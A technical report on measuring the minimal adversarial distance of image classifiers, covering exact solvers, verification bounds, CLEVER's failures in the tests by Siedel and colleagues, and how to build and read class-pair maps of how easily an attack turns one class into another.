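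An attack that succeeds at a smaller size shows that the old distance was too large and provides a better one to replace it. A few such cases are normal. Siedel and colleagues attacked 20 images on an ordinary network with both a gradient attack and HopSkipJump, which uses only the network's outputs. HopSkipJump did worse on average but found smaller ℓ∞ changes on some images.

Attacks adapted to a particular defence have overturned many claims of robustness. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, report that Athalye and colleagues broke seven of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. Adversarial training was among the strongest defences examined. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, give a longer list of failed defences, including detectors of adversarial inputs,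 systems that clean inputs before classification, and ensembles of weak defences.

Marro and Lombardi think these failures have a mathematical cause. An attacker only has to find one change that works, but a defender has to find network weights that make every permitted change fail. They prove that attacking a ReLU network is NP-complete, and that finding weights that make it robust, even on a single input, is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most theorists believe contains harder problems than NP does. The proof uses networks built to compute logical formulas, so it concerns the worst case, and a typical trained network may be easier to defend. The result is still a reason to distrust a new defence that has been tested only against attacks designed before it existed.

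### Exact distances in small networks

Only a lower bound can rule out a smaller adversarial change. If a proof shows that no change smaller than 0.19 alters the classifier's prediction, and an attack has found one of size 0.21 that does, the minimal distance lies between 0.19 and 0.21. For a ReLU network, an exact solver can compute the minimal distance exactly.

Carlini and colleagues used the solver Reluplex. Given a network written as linear equations and ReLU constraints, it either finds an adversarial example within a distance δ of the image or proves that none exists. They started with the interval from 0 to the distance found by CW, then repeatedly tested the midpoint and halved the interval until it was at most 0.001 wide. This takes about 6 tests for an ℓ∞ distance of 0.063 and about 13 for an ℓ1 distance of 7.55. Each ℓ1 test is also slower, because Reluplex needs an additional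 ReLU constraint for each of the 784 pixels.

Their network had fewer than 100 hidden units and classified MNIST digits with 97% accuracy. They took ten images and targeted all nine wrong classes for each, which gives 90 cases per row. The table shows the average targeted distances for the cases the solver finished.

| Training | Norm | Cases finished | CW distance | Exact distance | Average gap |
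|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Standard | ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues set aside the second row because so few cases finished, and conclude from the rest that good iterative attacks come close to the minimum. The unfinished cases weaken this conclusion a little. In the first row, CW found an average distance of 0.042 in the 38 finished cases and 0.063 over all 90, so the average for the 52 unfinished cases was about 0.078. The solver finished mainly where the boundary was near, so the gap between the attack's distance and the true minimum is unknown for more distant boundaries.

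Individual gaps were also much wider than the averages, with the exact distance in many cases 30% or 40% below the attack's. For one image of a 9, the difference ranged from 21% to 47% across the target classes. Gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and then settled in a poorer local minimum. Starting from random points did not help much, but a small step towards the exact solution was enough to redirect the attack towards it. Scionis and colleagues, however, worked with much larger networks and other attacks, and found that random restarts improved results enough to justify the extra queries. Any interpretation of a class-pair map built from a few images per cell should allow for errors of this size.

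The same experiment confirmed that adversarial training moves the boundary and doesn't merely defeat the attack. In the 35 cases where the exact computation finished for both networks under ℓ∞, the average exact distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack's averages rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The attack overestimated the distance by a similar proportion for both networks, so the comparison between them was nearly right. If a defence masked gradients, the attack would overestimate the distance by a larger proportion for the defended network, and the comparison would be misleading.

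A pool of attacks comes closer to the exact values than CW did alone. Marro and Lombardi compared seven attacks with exact distances on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The smallest distance found by the pool was on average 2.04% to 4.65% too large, depending on the setting. A statistical model could predict the exact distance from the pool's distance with an average R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect prediction. On networks of this kind, a researcher could therefore correct most of the error with a formula fitted on a few exactly solved images. It is not known whether the same formula holds for a network a thousand times larger.

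### Guaranteed lower bounds for somewhat larger networks

Exact solvers are still too slow for large networks, although *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) lists two faster successors to the Reluplex method. Marro and Lombardi show that proving that no adversarial examples exist is coNP-complete for ReLU networks.

Incomplete verification gives up exactness for speed. It computes a range for each unit that is certain to contain every value the unit can take within the budget, then carries these ranges through the network. If the true class still leads in the worst case, no change within the budget can flip the answer. However, the computed worst case may be impossible. For example, suppose the input is a single value of 0.5, two units a and b both copy it, and the true class leads by 0.2 + a − b. The copies always cancel, so the lead stays at 0.2 and no change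 can flip the answer. But with a budget of ε, the ranges for a and b are both 0.5 ± ε, and simple range arithmetic allows a to be at its lowest while b is at its highest. This gives a worst-case lead of 0.2 − 2ε, so the proof fails from ε = 0.1 onwards. Such errors build up over many layers, so the certified distance can be far below the true one.

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) write in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* that many of these methods work only for fully connected networks or fairly small convolutional ones. Newer methods such as β-CROWN, which splits the problem by whether a ReLU unit's input is positive or negative, handle larger networks but are suited mainly to ℓ∞ distances and ReLU networks.

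Brau and colleagues propose an estimate of the ℓ2 distance that takes less computation. From the image, they follow the gradient direction in a straight line until they meet the boundary. This line is at least as long as the minimal distance without pixel limits, and close to a smooth boundary it can't be much longer. For the parabola from the section on attacks, the line from (0.5, 0) meets the boundary after 0.189, only 1% more than the true distance of 0.188. But the line from (1, 1) misses the parabola altogether, so it gives no estimate.

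Brau and colleagues bound the error within a zone around the network's boundary, which turns the length of the line into a lower bound on the true minimum distance. The width of the zone depends on how strongly the boundary bends, and they estimate it from experiments. Attacks found no adversarial example closer than the resulting bounds, but the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimated width.

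Randomised smoothing reaches much larger networks by changing the classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and outputs the class that wins most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each pixel value and the winning class has probability p > ½, no change with an ℓ2 size below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified distance is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. In practice, p comes from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds with a stated high probability. Brau and colleagues point out that it applies to the new, smoothed classifier. It gives no lower bound for the original network, whose robustness curve may be far lower.

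### CLEVER and other estimates from samples

Sampling offers a number for networks of any size. The best-known score is CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018. It relies on the same kind of lower bound as the method of Hein and Andriushchenko: if the gap g to a wrong class shrinks at a rate of at most L within a radius R, no change smaller than both g/L and R can close it. For a large network, nobody can compute L exactly, so CLEVER estimates it:

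1. Draw random points within radius R of the image and divide them into batches.
2. Compute the size of the gap's gradient at each point, using the dual norm, and keep the largest value in each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these largest values. This distribution has an upper end point, which serves as the estimate of L.
4. Take the smaller of g/L and R, and repeat for every wrong class. The smallest result is the score.

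For the parabola and the input (1, 1), the gap is 2. The steepest slope within a radius of 3 is 8.06, which gives a lower bound of 0.25 on the distance. Within a radius of 1.3, the steepest slope is 4.71, which raises the bound to 0.42. Both bounds are valid but far below the true distance of 1.30.

The more serious problem is that random points may miss the steep region. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so almost all random points within an ℓ2 radius of 1 lie very close to the image along any one chosen direction. If the gap falls sharply only beyond a flat boundary 0.2 away, fewer than one point in 10²⁸ lies beyond it. CLEVER's original setting draws 500 batches of 1,024 points, or 512,000 in all, and would practically never reach that region. Fitting a distribution to the sampled slopes doesn't help, because none of them reflects the drop. The estimate of L is then too small and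 the supposed lower bound too large. A network with masked gradients produces the same error, and Siedel and colleagues cite Goodfellow's detailed account of it.

Other sampling methods assess only robustness to random changes. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) estimates the adversarial density, which is the share of inputs around an image that the network misclassifies. Its algorithm, PROVERO, could give high-confidence results where existing verifiers reached no conclusion. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) looks for the largest radius within which this share stays below a chosen limit, with a user-set error bound, and reports that the method scales to large networks. These results are sound for random changes, but they can't replace the minimal distance. In the example just given, the density is practically zero at a radius of 1 although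 an adversarial example exists at 0.2.

### The test by Siedel and colleagues

Siedel and colleagues tried to bound the minimal adversarial distance from above with attacks and from below with CLEVER. They used three CIFAR-10 networks of similar design: one with standard training, one with additional training on randomly altered and noisy images (here called noise-trained), and one with adversarial training.

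The attack takes small PGD steps, checking the predicted class after each one, and stops as soon as the class is wrong. The steps were 0.0003 in ℓ∞, 0.005 in ℓ2 and 0.2 in ℓ1, with at most 500 steps per image, or 10,000 for the adversarially trained network. The step size limits how finely the attack can measure distances. On the standard network, the average ℓ∞ distance was 0.0052, so a step of 0.0003 is about 6% of it, while a step of 1/255 would be 75%. With large steps, the distances clustered at a few values.

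The attack stops at its first success and doesn't search along the boundary for a nearer point. Siedel and colleagues therefore ran a second attack on every image and kept the smaller distance. The second attack was HopSkipJump for ℓ∞, CW for ℓ2, and EAD (a relative of CW that favours sparse changes) for ℓ1. In ℓ2, the first attack was competitive with CW, which took about 40 times as long. In ℓ1, EAD was better on almost every image. The comparison behind these choices covered only 20 images.

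They wrote their own loop because the tools in the ART library did not do the job:

- The PGD variants and AutoAttack used their whole budget and did not stop when the class changed.
- DeepFool and NewtonFool, which are meant to find small changes, often returned large ones in ℓ∞.
- ART's own "Empirical Robustness" measure worked only with an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, and its distances were not competitive.

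Siedel and colleagues acknowledge that another library may give better results. DeepFool's poor results are probably not due to ART alone, since Cinà and colleagues measured its ℓ2 optimality at 32.3% in ART and only 40.6% in Foolbox.

The attack distances separated the networks well. The average ℓ2 distance over 500 images was 0.146 for the standard network, 0.305 for the noise-trained one and 1.78 for the adversarially trained one. A PGD test at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gave accuracies of 0% and 1.4% for the first two, even though noise training had doubled the distance. The figure of 1.78 is less certain because both attacks failed on 4% of the images, and Siedel and colleagues assigned these the largest distance found on the other images.

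CLEVER did much worse. Its score can't be a lower bound on the true minimum distance if the score is larger than a distance already found. The table gives the share of images with this error in ℓ2.

| Network | Points per batch / batches | Time for 500 images | Average score | Wrong lower bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 / 5 | 0.25 hours | 0.117 | 37.3% |
| Standard | 100 / 50 | 1.9 hours | 0.099 | 20.3% |
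| Standard | 1,024 / 500 | 18.6 hours | 0.090 | 15.3% |
| Noise-trained | 5 / 5 | 0.22 hours | 0.303 | 36.4% |
| Noise-trained | 100 / 50 | 3.2 hours | 0.174 | 18.5% |
| Noise-trained | 1,024 / 500 | 32.5 hours | 0.161 | 17.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 1,024 / 500 | 31.3 hours | 0.402 | 13.9% |

The error rate fell slowly as the number of samples grew. For the noise-trained network, going from 5,000 to 512,000 points per image took ten times as long and lowered the error rate by only one percentage point. The true error rates may be higher, because a score can exceed the minimal distance and still be below the distance the attacks found.

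In ℓ∞, 54% of the scores for the noise-trained network were wrong. Even their average, 0.0128, was above the average attack distance of 0.0102, although the scores are supposed to be lower bounds and the attack distances are upper bounds. Siedel and colleagues suspect that training on random noise made the network smooth at the random points that CLEVER samples, but not in the worst direction. In ℓ1, the scores for the standard network were instead far too low. They averaged 0.18, against an attack distance of 3.66, and many were zero.

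Siedel and colleagues suggest using each image's own attack distance as the sampling radius instead of the largest distance in the test set. The parabola example supports using a smaller radius to get tighter scores, but the samples can still miss the steepest slope. They recommend verification with guarantees when someone will rely on the lower bound.

### Which check suits which network

The main limit is size, although the norm and the type of network also matter.

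| Network | Practical check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred units at most | Exact solver, started from the attack's distance | The minimal distance within a set tolerance, where the solver finishes |
| Fully connected or small convolutional networks for MNIST or CIFAR-10 | Incomplete verification and a pool of attacks | A range that contains the minimal distance, often a wide one |
| Large CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks | A pool of attacks with at least one that uses no gradients, plus an adapted attack if the network has an unusual defence | An upper bound, with no guarantee of how close it is |

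CLEVER is missing from the table because its score is neither a reliable lower bound nor cheap.

Carlini and colleagues suggest testing a defence for a large network by applying it to a small network and computing the exact distances there. If the defence doesn't increase them, it probably won't work on the large network either. An increase is encouraging, but it is proven only for the small network and the images tested.

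## Building a map of class pairs

A robustness curve shows how many images an attack can flip at each budget, but not which classes the network mistakes them for. A class-pair map adds this information. It is a matrix with one row per source class and one column per target class, and each cell measures how easily an attack turns images of the source class into the target class. Researchers have filled the cells with four different measures:

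- the number of untargeted attacks that start in the source class and end in the target class
- the mean or median found distance of attacks aimed at the target class
- the share of those targeted attacks that succeed within a budget ε
- a score that combines distance and success rate

### Two maps of the same twelve images

The log of cats, dogs and trucks contains everything needed for the first two measures. The left half of the table shows how many untargeted attacks ended in each class, and the right half gives the mean targeted distance.

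| Source class | Count: cat | Count: dog | Count: truck | Distance: cat | Distance: dog | Distance: truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | – | 3 | 0 | – | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Dog | 4 | – | 0 | 0.60 | – | 1.10 |
| Truck | 4 | 0 | – | 1.06 | 1.40 to 1.55 | – |

The attack moved every truck into the cat class, so the truck–dog cell of the count map is empty. The cat–truck cell is empty too, although the cat–truck distance is much shorter than the truck–dog distance. The truck–cat and dog–cat cells both contain a 4, although the trucks are nearly twice as far from cat as the dogs are. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) describes a count map as an "indirect distance map", since an untargeted attack should move towards the closest class. But the counts only show which class is nearest, not the distance to each class.

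The fourth cat appears in neither map because the network already classifies it as a dog. It belongs in the confusion matrix, the usual table of errors on unaltered images. Including it with a distance of 0 would lower the cat–dog mean from 0.38 to 0.29 and mix ordinary errors with adversarial ones. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) uses a slightly different rule, which excludes an image only from attacks aimed at its own class or at the class the network already assigns it. Under that rule, the fourth cat would still be attacked with truck as the target.

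Raw counts also depend on how often the attacks succeed. *One-Index Vector Quantization Based Adversarial Attack on Image Classification* (2024) plots the number of CIFAR-10 images that moved from each class to each other class. A cell with 30 images holds three quarters of its row if 40 attacks on that class succeeded, but a third if 90 did. Dividing each cell by the number of successful attacks in its row gives the share that ended in each class, separately from how often the attacks succeed.

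A run counts toward the targeted map only if the network outputs the target class. This excludes FAB's "targeted" version and the targeted runs of Scionis and colleagues, where any misclassification counts as a success. If an untargeted run reaches class t with a smaller change than the run aimed at t, the smaller distance replaces the larger one in the targeted map.

We can also compute the success rate at any budget from the same log. At ε = 0.5, the attack gets 67% of the cats classified as dog and 25% of the dogs classified as cat. The rate is 0% in every other cell, so the more distant pairs can't be told apart at this budget. At ε = 1.0, those other cells range from 0% for truck–dog to 67% for cat–truck, but cat–dog and dog–cat are both at 100% and can no longer be told apart.

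One-pixel attacks use a very small budget of this kind. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) shows untargeted and targeted one-pixel maps for the same networks, with the number of successes in each cell. In *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017), attacks reached more target classes with three or five pixels than with one, so a cell with no successes in a one-pixel map may have some at a slightly larger budget.

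A researcher can also fix the success rate and measure how large a change it requires. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* reports both versions for all pairs. With the success rate fixed at 50%, the required size is the median distance.

### Failed runs within a cell

The truck–dog cell contains a range because one of its four runs failed. Dropping the failed run gives a mean of 1.40, and setting its distance to the cap of 2.0 gives 1.55. The median is 1.45 for any missing distance above the cap.

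Suppose the run on the third truck, which gave a distance of 1.5, had also failed. Dropping both failures lowers the mean to 1.35, so the pair looks closer because the attack did worse. Setting both to the cap raises the mean to 1.68. The median would have no definite value, since half the runs failed, but it would be above 1.7.

Such failures distort a map more than they distort a single average, because they tend to occur in the cells with the longest distances. Dropping them can therefore change the order of the pairs.

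*σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) records a failed attack as an infinite distance and reports median distances. In its tests, the Brendel–Bethge attack succeeded on 14.7% of images for one CIFAR-10 network, which made the median infinite. On another network it succeeded on 58.6%, and the median was finite, at 33 altered values, despite the failures. Each cell of a map therefore needs the attack's success rate as well as the median distance.

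When every attempt in a cell fails, the cap is usually too low or the attack too weak. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* found no pair, among those it examined, for which a targeted attack was practically impossible.

### The saliency-map attack of 2015

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced maps of this kind for neural networks. They measured distance in ℓ0, as the percentage of an image's pixels that the attack altered. Their attack aims at a target class t and adds pixels two at a time:

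1. Compute how fast each class's output changes with each pixel. The attack uses the outputs before they become probabilities, because that last conversion makes the derivatives extreme.
2. For every pair of pixels, add up the two derivatives for the target class and call the sum α. Add up the derivatives for all the other classes and call that sum β.
3. Consider only pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, which raise the target and lower the rest. Choose the pair with the largest value of −αβ.
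4. Set both pixels to full brightness and remove them from the search.
5. Stop when the network outputs t, when the number of altered pixels reaches the cap, or when no pixels are left.

The attack uses pairs because few single pixels pass the test in step 3. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes, and a second has −0.5 and −6. Each fails alone, but their sums are α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, so the pair passes with a score of 26.6. The attack must search 306,936 pairs for a digit of 784 pixels. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has more than ten billion pairs of values.

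The search is greedy and never takes a pixel back, so an early choice that later proves unnecessary stays in the count.

Papernot and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network that classified 99.41% of the MNIST test digits correctly. They took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and ran the attack on each image once for every wrong class, for a total of 270,000 runs. Each run could alter at most 14.5% of the pixels, because a higher cap hardly raised the success rate. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of the runs, and each run took less than a second. Successful runs altered 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 pixels. The average was 4.44% when failed runs were included at the cap.

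A second version of the attack darkens pixels instead of brightening them. It succeeded in 64.7% of 9,000 runs, and in those it altered 3.62% of the pixels on average. That average is lower than the first version's, but it leaves out the failed runs. Counting them at the same cap of 14.5% raises it to about 7.5%.

Papernot and colleagues also retrained the network with 18,000 adversarial examples. The success rate then fell by 7.2% and the average distortion rose by 37.5%, so by both measures the attack had become harder on this network.

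### The success and distortion matrices

Papernot and colleagues built two matrices from the 90,000 runs on test images, about 1,000 per class pair. One gives the success rate for each pair, and the other gives the average distortion of the successful runs.

The rows of the success matrix show that 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while 1, 7 and 9 were easy. The columns show that 1 and 7 were hard targets, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy ones. The distortion matrix has much the same pattern, with the largest changes in the column for 1. That column also has the lowest success rates, so its averages leave out the most failures and understate the distance more than the averages in other columns do.

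Some of this pattern may come from the attack rather than the network. The digits are bright strokes on a dark background, so an attack that only brightens pixels can add strokes but not erase them. Turning an 8 into a 1 would be easier if the attack could also darken pixels. An attack that can do both would show how much of the difficulty remains.

### The hardness measure

Papernot and colleagues then combined the two matrices into a single score, the hardness of a pair:

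H(s, t) = ∫ D(τ) dτ

Here τ is the success rate and D(τ) is the average distortion at that success rate. To estimate the integral, they set nine caps on the distortion, rising from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels. The fourth cap is 5.1% and the fifth is 7.7%. Each cap k gives a success rate τₖ and an average distortion Dₖ, and the trapezoidal rule adds up the area between them:

H(s, t) ≈ Σ (τₖ₊₁ − τₖ) · (Dₖ₊₁ + Dₖ) / 2

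Each cap had its own 9,000 runs, about 100 per pair. One set of runs would have been enough, since the cap only determines when the attack stops. A run that succeeds at 6% counts as a failure at the first four caps and a success at the other five.

Papernot and colleagues consider the hardness matrix more accurate than the distortion matrix because it uses several caps. But the formula can give a lower score to a pair on which the attack succeeds less often and needs more distortion. If the attack always succeeds on one pair at a distortion of 4%, D is 4 for every success rate from 0 to 1, so the hardness is 4. If it succeeds on another pair only half the time, at 6%, D is 6 but the success rate stops at 0.5, so the hardness is 3.

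The integral stops at the highest success rate reached, so each failure counts as a distance of 0. If each failure counted as the highest cap, 38.3%, the second pair would score about 22.

The score also falls when the images of a pair need different amounts of distortion. If half need 2% and half need 6%, the mean is 4%, the same as for the first pair. But D is the average over the successes so far, which starts at 2% and reaches 4% only at the end, so the integral is about 2.6%.

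Neither fault had much effect in the original study, where nearly all runs succeeded at the higher caps and the hardness matrix looked like the distortion matrix. On a network trained for robustness, many runs can fail, and the hardest pairs could then look easy. The median distance, or the mean with failures set to the cap, is safer and needs no integral.

### Scores that predict a distance without an attack

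Papernot and colleagues also wanted to know which images are vulnerable before attacking them. They proposed a score called the "adversarial distance" of an image x to a class t:

A(x, t) = 1 − (share of pixels that pass the test in step 3 at the start of the attack)

In practice, the score was based on pairs of pixels rather than single pixels. A score close to 1 means that few changes would help the attacker. The scores, averaged over 1,000 images, formed a matrix that resembled the hardness matrix.

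Despite its name, this score does not measure a minimal adversarial distance or the size of any change. In a linear classifier, the derivatives are the weights, which are the same for every image. A(x, t) is therefore the same for an image next to the boundary as for one far from it, while the true distance grows with the gap between the two classes. In a deep network, the derivatives vary from image to image, so the score can carry some information about the distance, but only an attack can show how much.

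*Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes another score of this type. It computes the distance between classes in four ways, arranges the results in an "adversarial map" and uses the map to identify susceptible classes. Such a map needs the same check against real attacks.

### Sparse attacks since 2015

Later attacks find much smaller sets of pixels. The ℓ0 version of CW works in the opposite direction to the saliency-map attack. It starts by changing the whole image, then undoes the changes to the pixels that matter least. In its designers' tests on MNIST with random target classes, it changed 16 pixels on average, while the saliency-map attack changed 56.

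The σ-zero attack replaces the count of altered values with a smooth approximation. In tests by Cinà and colleagues, it reduced the median number of altered values from 52 with FMN to 32 on the most robust of their CIFAR-10 networks, and from 58 to 23 on one ImageNet network. The Brendel–Bethge attack came close when it started from misclassified images, but σ-zero was about 100 times faster on one of the ImageNet networks. These results are untargeted, so they can't be compared directly with the 32 pixels of the original saliency-map study. To fill a targeted map, σ-zero would need a different loss, based on how far the highest-scoring other class is ahead of the target class.

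It is less clear which attack is strongest at a fixed budget. The attack in *Sparse-PGD* (2024) splits the change into a mask of the pixels it may alter and a list of how much to alter them. Cinà and colleagues found that σ-zero did better than this attack and two other fixed-budget attacks in 17 of 18 comparisons.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) instead calls Sparse-PGD the strongest attack with gradient access for a fixed number of pixels. On CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, σ-zero failed on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images as sAA, which combines two versions of Sparse-PGD with a random search. The ratio for PGD₀, an older attack, was in the same range.

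A combination of three attacks has an obvious advantage over a single one. The two comparisons also seem to count changes differently. Cinà and colleagues treat the three colour values of a pixel as separate inputs, so recolouring one pixel can count as three changes, whereas under a pixel budget it counts as one. An ℓ0 map of colour images therefore needs a stated unit. For greyscale digits the two counts are the same.

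### One representative image per class

A targeted map takes many runs, and comparing dozens of networks multiplies that number. Burkard and Lagesse (2019), in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, tried using only one image per class. They redefined "adversarial distance" as the ℓ2 distance that a targeted CW attack finds, which this report calls a found distance.

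They first attacked 100 MNIST images of each class and averaged the distances to each target class. From each class they then chose the image whose distances were closest to these averages. A map based on these ten images takes 90 attack runs instead of 9,000, and they judged its values and patterns comparable to those of the full map.

Part of this agreement arises because they chose the images to match the averages on that same network. An image that is typical for one network may be unusually close to a boundary in another. A single image also can't show how much the distances vary within its class.

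To measure how much the results change from one training run to the next, Burkard and Lagesse trained the same network 100 times and attacked the same ten images each time. The mean over all 90 pairs averaged 2.28, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 across runs. Removing a random half of the input pixels during training raised the mean to 2.63, an increase of more than ten standard deviations, so the effect was detectable on these ten images.

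Single cells are less stable than their mean. The smallest of the 90 distances had a standard deviation of 0.1. If the cells varied independently, a standard deviation of 0.03 in their mean would correspond to 0.28 in each cell. The shortcut is suitable for comparing the averages of many similar networks, but not for deciding whether class 3 is closer to class 8 than to class 5.

### How many images a cell needs

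In a targeted map of 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images, each of the nine cells in a row uses all of the roughly 100 images of that row's class. A success rate near 50% then has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such cells in different rows has a standard error of 7 points.

Attacking the full test set, with 1,000 images per class, lowers the standard error of a cell to 1.6 points. The attack takes 90,000 runs of 1,000 queries each, or 90 million passes through the classifier. In batches of 500, at a tenth of a second per batch, the passes take five hours.

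The count map has fewer data points per cell, because each image enters only one cell. With 100 successful attacks in a row and nine possible destinations, the average cell has 11 entries. A class that receives 1% of the row's errors on average has a 37% chance of an empty cell. If a cell is empty after 100 attacks, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true share is below 3%.

For a median distance, the interval comes from the sorted list. With 100 images, it runs from the 40th to the 61st smallest distance and contains the true median with a probability of about 96%. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it works with failures in the list as long as at least 61 runs succeed. With only four images, as in the invented log, even the range from the smallest distance to the largest contains the true median with a probability of 87.5%.

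The bootstrap is the simplest way to compute a confidence interval for a mean distance. Because the cells of a row share their images, each resample should draw whole images and recompute the entire row. Two cells in the same row also allow a paired comparison, which subtracts one distance from the other for each image and computes the interval for the average difference.

A map of 90 cells produces some extreme values by chance. If each cell has a 95% interval, four or five of the intervals will miss the true value on average. Anyone who picks out the most vulnerable pair after seeing the map therefore needs wider intervals. To be 95% sure that all 90 intervals hold at once, each must extend about 3.5 standard errors on each side instead of 2. For a success rate near 50% measured on 100 images, that is about 17 percentage points on each side. An easier solution is to choose the suspicious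 pairs using half of the images and test them on the other half.

### Grouping the classes of ImageNet

ImageNet has 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 ordered pairs of classes. Its validation set has 50 images per class, so a cell with a value near 50% would have a standard error of 7 percentage points even if every image were attacked. Attacking every image for every pair would require about 50 million runs, which would take about 19 months at 1,000 queries per run in batches of 100.

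An untargeted map is feasible to compute, but its 50,000 results could fill at most 5% of the cells. In practice they fill fewer, because many attacks end in the same classes. In an extreme case from *Almost for Free* (2026), 39.1% of the successful attacks on one network ended in the class "window screen". An even spread would give each class 0.1%. With larger changes, the most common class was "swing", at 20.1%. The attack applies a learned filter to the images instead of searching for the smallest change to each one, which probably adds to the concentration.

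Grouping the classes makes a targeted map possible. With ten groups, such as birds, dogs and vehicles, there are 100 cells. The attack can aim at a whole group H by closing the gap

max fₖ(x + δ) over classes outside H − max fₖ(x + δ) over classes in H.

It then needs one run per group instead of one per class. For 1,000 images and ten groups, this makes 10,000 runs, or 10 million passes, compared with 999 million passes when each class is targeted separately. When the target is the image's own group, the image's true class must be excluded from H.

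In the invented log, cats and dogs could form a group of pets. The mean distance is 1.06 both from truck to the nearest pet class and from pets to truck, and 0.51 within the group. A grouped map therefore has entries on its diagonal, and these are often the shortest distances.

Groups of unequal size bias the map. An attack can succeed by reaching any class in a group, so a group of 100 classes will tend to look closer than a group of five even if its individual classes are no more vulnerable. Using groups of similar size reduces this bias. The researcher should also fix the groups before looking at the distances, because any pattern used to form the groups will reappear in the results.

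### Colours and labels

The colour scale needs a label showing which end marks the easy pairs. Dark cells mark easy pairs in the success matrix of Papernot and colleagues, but hard pairs in their hardness matrix. The axes also need labels, because a reader who swaps rows and columns will mistake classes that are easy to attack for classes that are easy to reach.

The diagonal of an ungrouped map should be blank. If the plotting program fills it with zeros, they take the colour of the most vulnerable pairs and stretch the scale, which makes the real differences harder to see. Cells without any runs and cells where more than half the runs failed need their own marks, such as grey and hatching, so that readers can tell missing distances from long ones.

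A ten-class map has room for the value and its interval in each cell. For larger maps, a second heatmap can show the interval widths. Maps of two networks need the same class order and the same colour scale, since most programs otherwise fit the colours to each matrix, which would make a weak network look like a robust one. The change between two networks is clearer in a map of the difference in each cell, with a neutral colour at zero and a mark on the cells whose interval excludes zero.

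## What the maps show about the classes a network confuses

The distance from cat to dog may be short because cats lie close to every boundary or because dogs are easy to reach from every class, rather than because the network represents the two similarly. Before drawing a conclusion about a pair, we have to subtract the effects shared across its row and column of the map.

### Splitting a cell into its parts

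We can write each cell of a distance map as

d(s, t) = m + aₛ + bₜ + rₛₜ.

Here m is the mean of all the cells. The source effect aₛ is negative if images of class s are easy to turn into other classes, and the target effect bₜ is negative if class t is easy to reach from other classes. The remainder rₛₜ is specific to the pair. The source effects sum to zero, as do the target effects, and a least-squares fit minimizes the sum of the squared remainders.

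Row averages are not quite right as source effects, because the blank diagonal removes a different column from each row. For a complete map of K classes, with row totals Rₛ and column totals Cₛ, the exact solution is

aₛ = [(K − 1)(Rₛ − (K − 1)m) + (Cₛ − (K − 1)m)] / (K(K − 2)),

and swapping R and C gives bₛ. The log of cats, dogs and trucks is too small for this, since its six cells have to determine five quantities. The invented map below has four classes and a mean of 1.0, with the remainders in brackets.

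| Source class | To cat | To dog | To car | To truck | Source effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | – | 0.6 (−0.2) | 1.0 (+0.1) | 0.9 (+0.1) | −0.2 |
| Dog | 0.6 (−0.2) | – | 1.1 (+0.1) | 1.0 (+0.1) | −0.1 |
| Car | 1.2 (+0.1) | 1.3 (+0.1) | – | 1.0 (−0.2) | +0.2 |
| Truck | 1.1 (+0.1) | 1.2 (+0.1) | 1.0 (−0.2) | – | +0.1 |
| Target effect | −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | 0 | |

Cat has a row total of 2.5 and a column total of 2.9, so its source effect is [3 × (2.5 − 3) + (2.9 − 3)]/8 = −0.2.

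The distances from cat to car and from car to truck are both 1.0. Cars are far from most boundaries, so the row and column effects predict 1.2 for car–truck, and the pair is closer than expected. For cat–car they predict 0.9, so that pair is further apart than expected.

Taking logarithms of the distances first makes two networks easier to compare. Otherwise, a network whose distances are all twice as long also has remainders twice as large, even though the pattern is the same.

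### What each part implies about similarity

A negative source effect means that relatively small changes to a class's images can make the network assign them to another class, but it does not show which class is similar. The class may have several neighbours, or its images may vary so much that many of them lie near a decision boundary.

A negative target effect is even weaker evidence of similarity. In the ImageNet example from the previous section, 39.1% of successful attacks ended in the class "window screen", but so many photographs are unlikely to resemble window screens. The network seems to assign images with a certain kind of texture to this class, whatever else they show.

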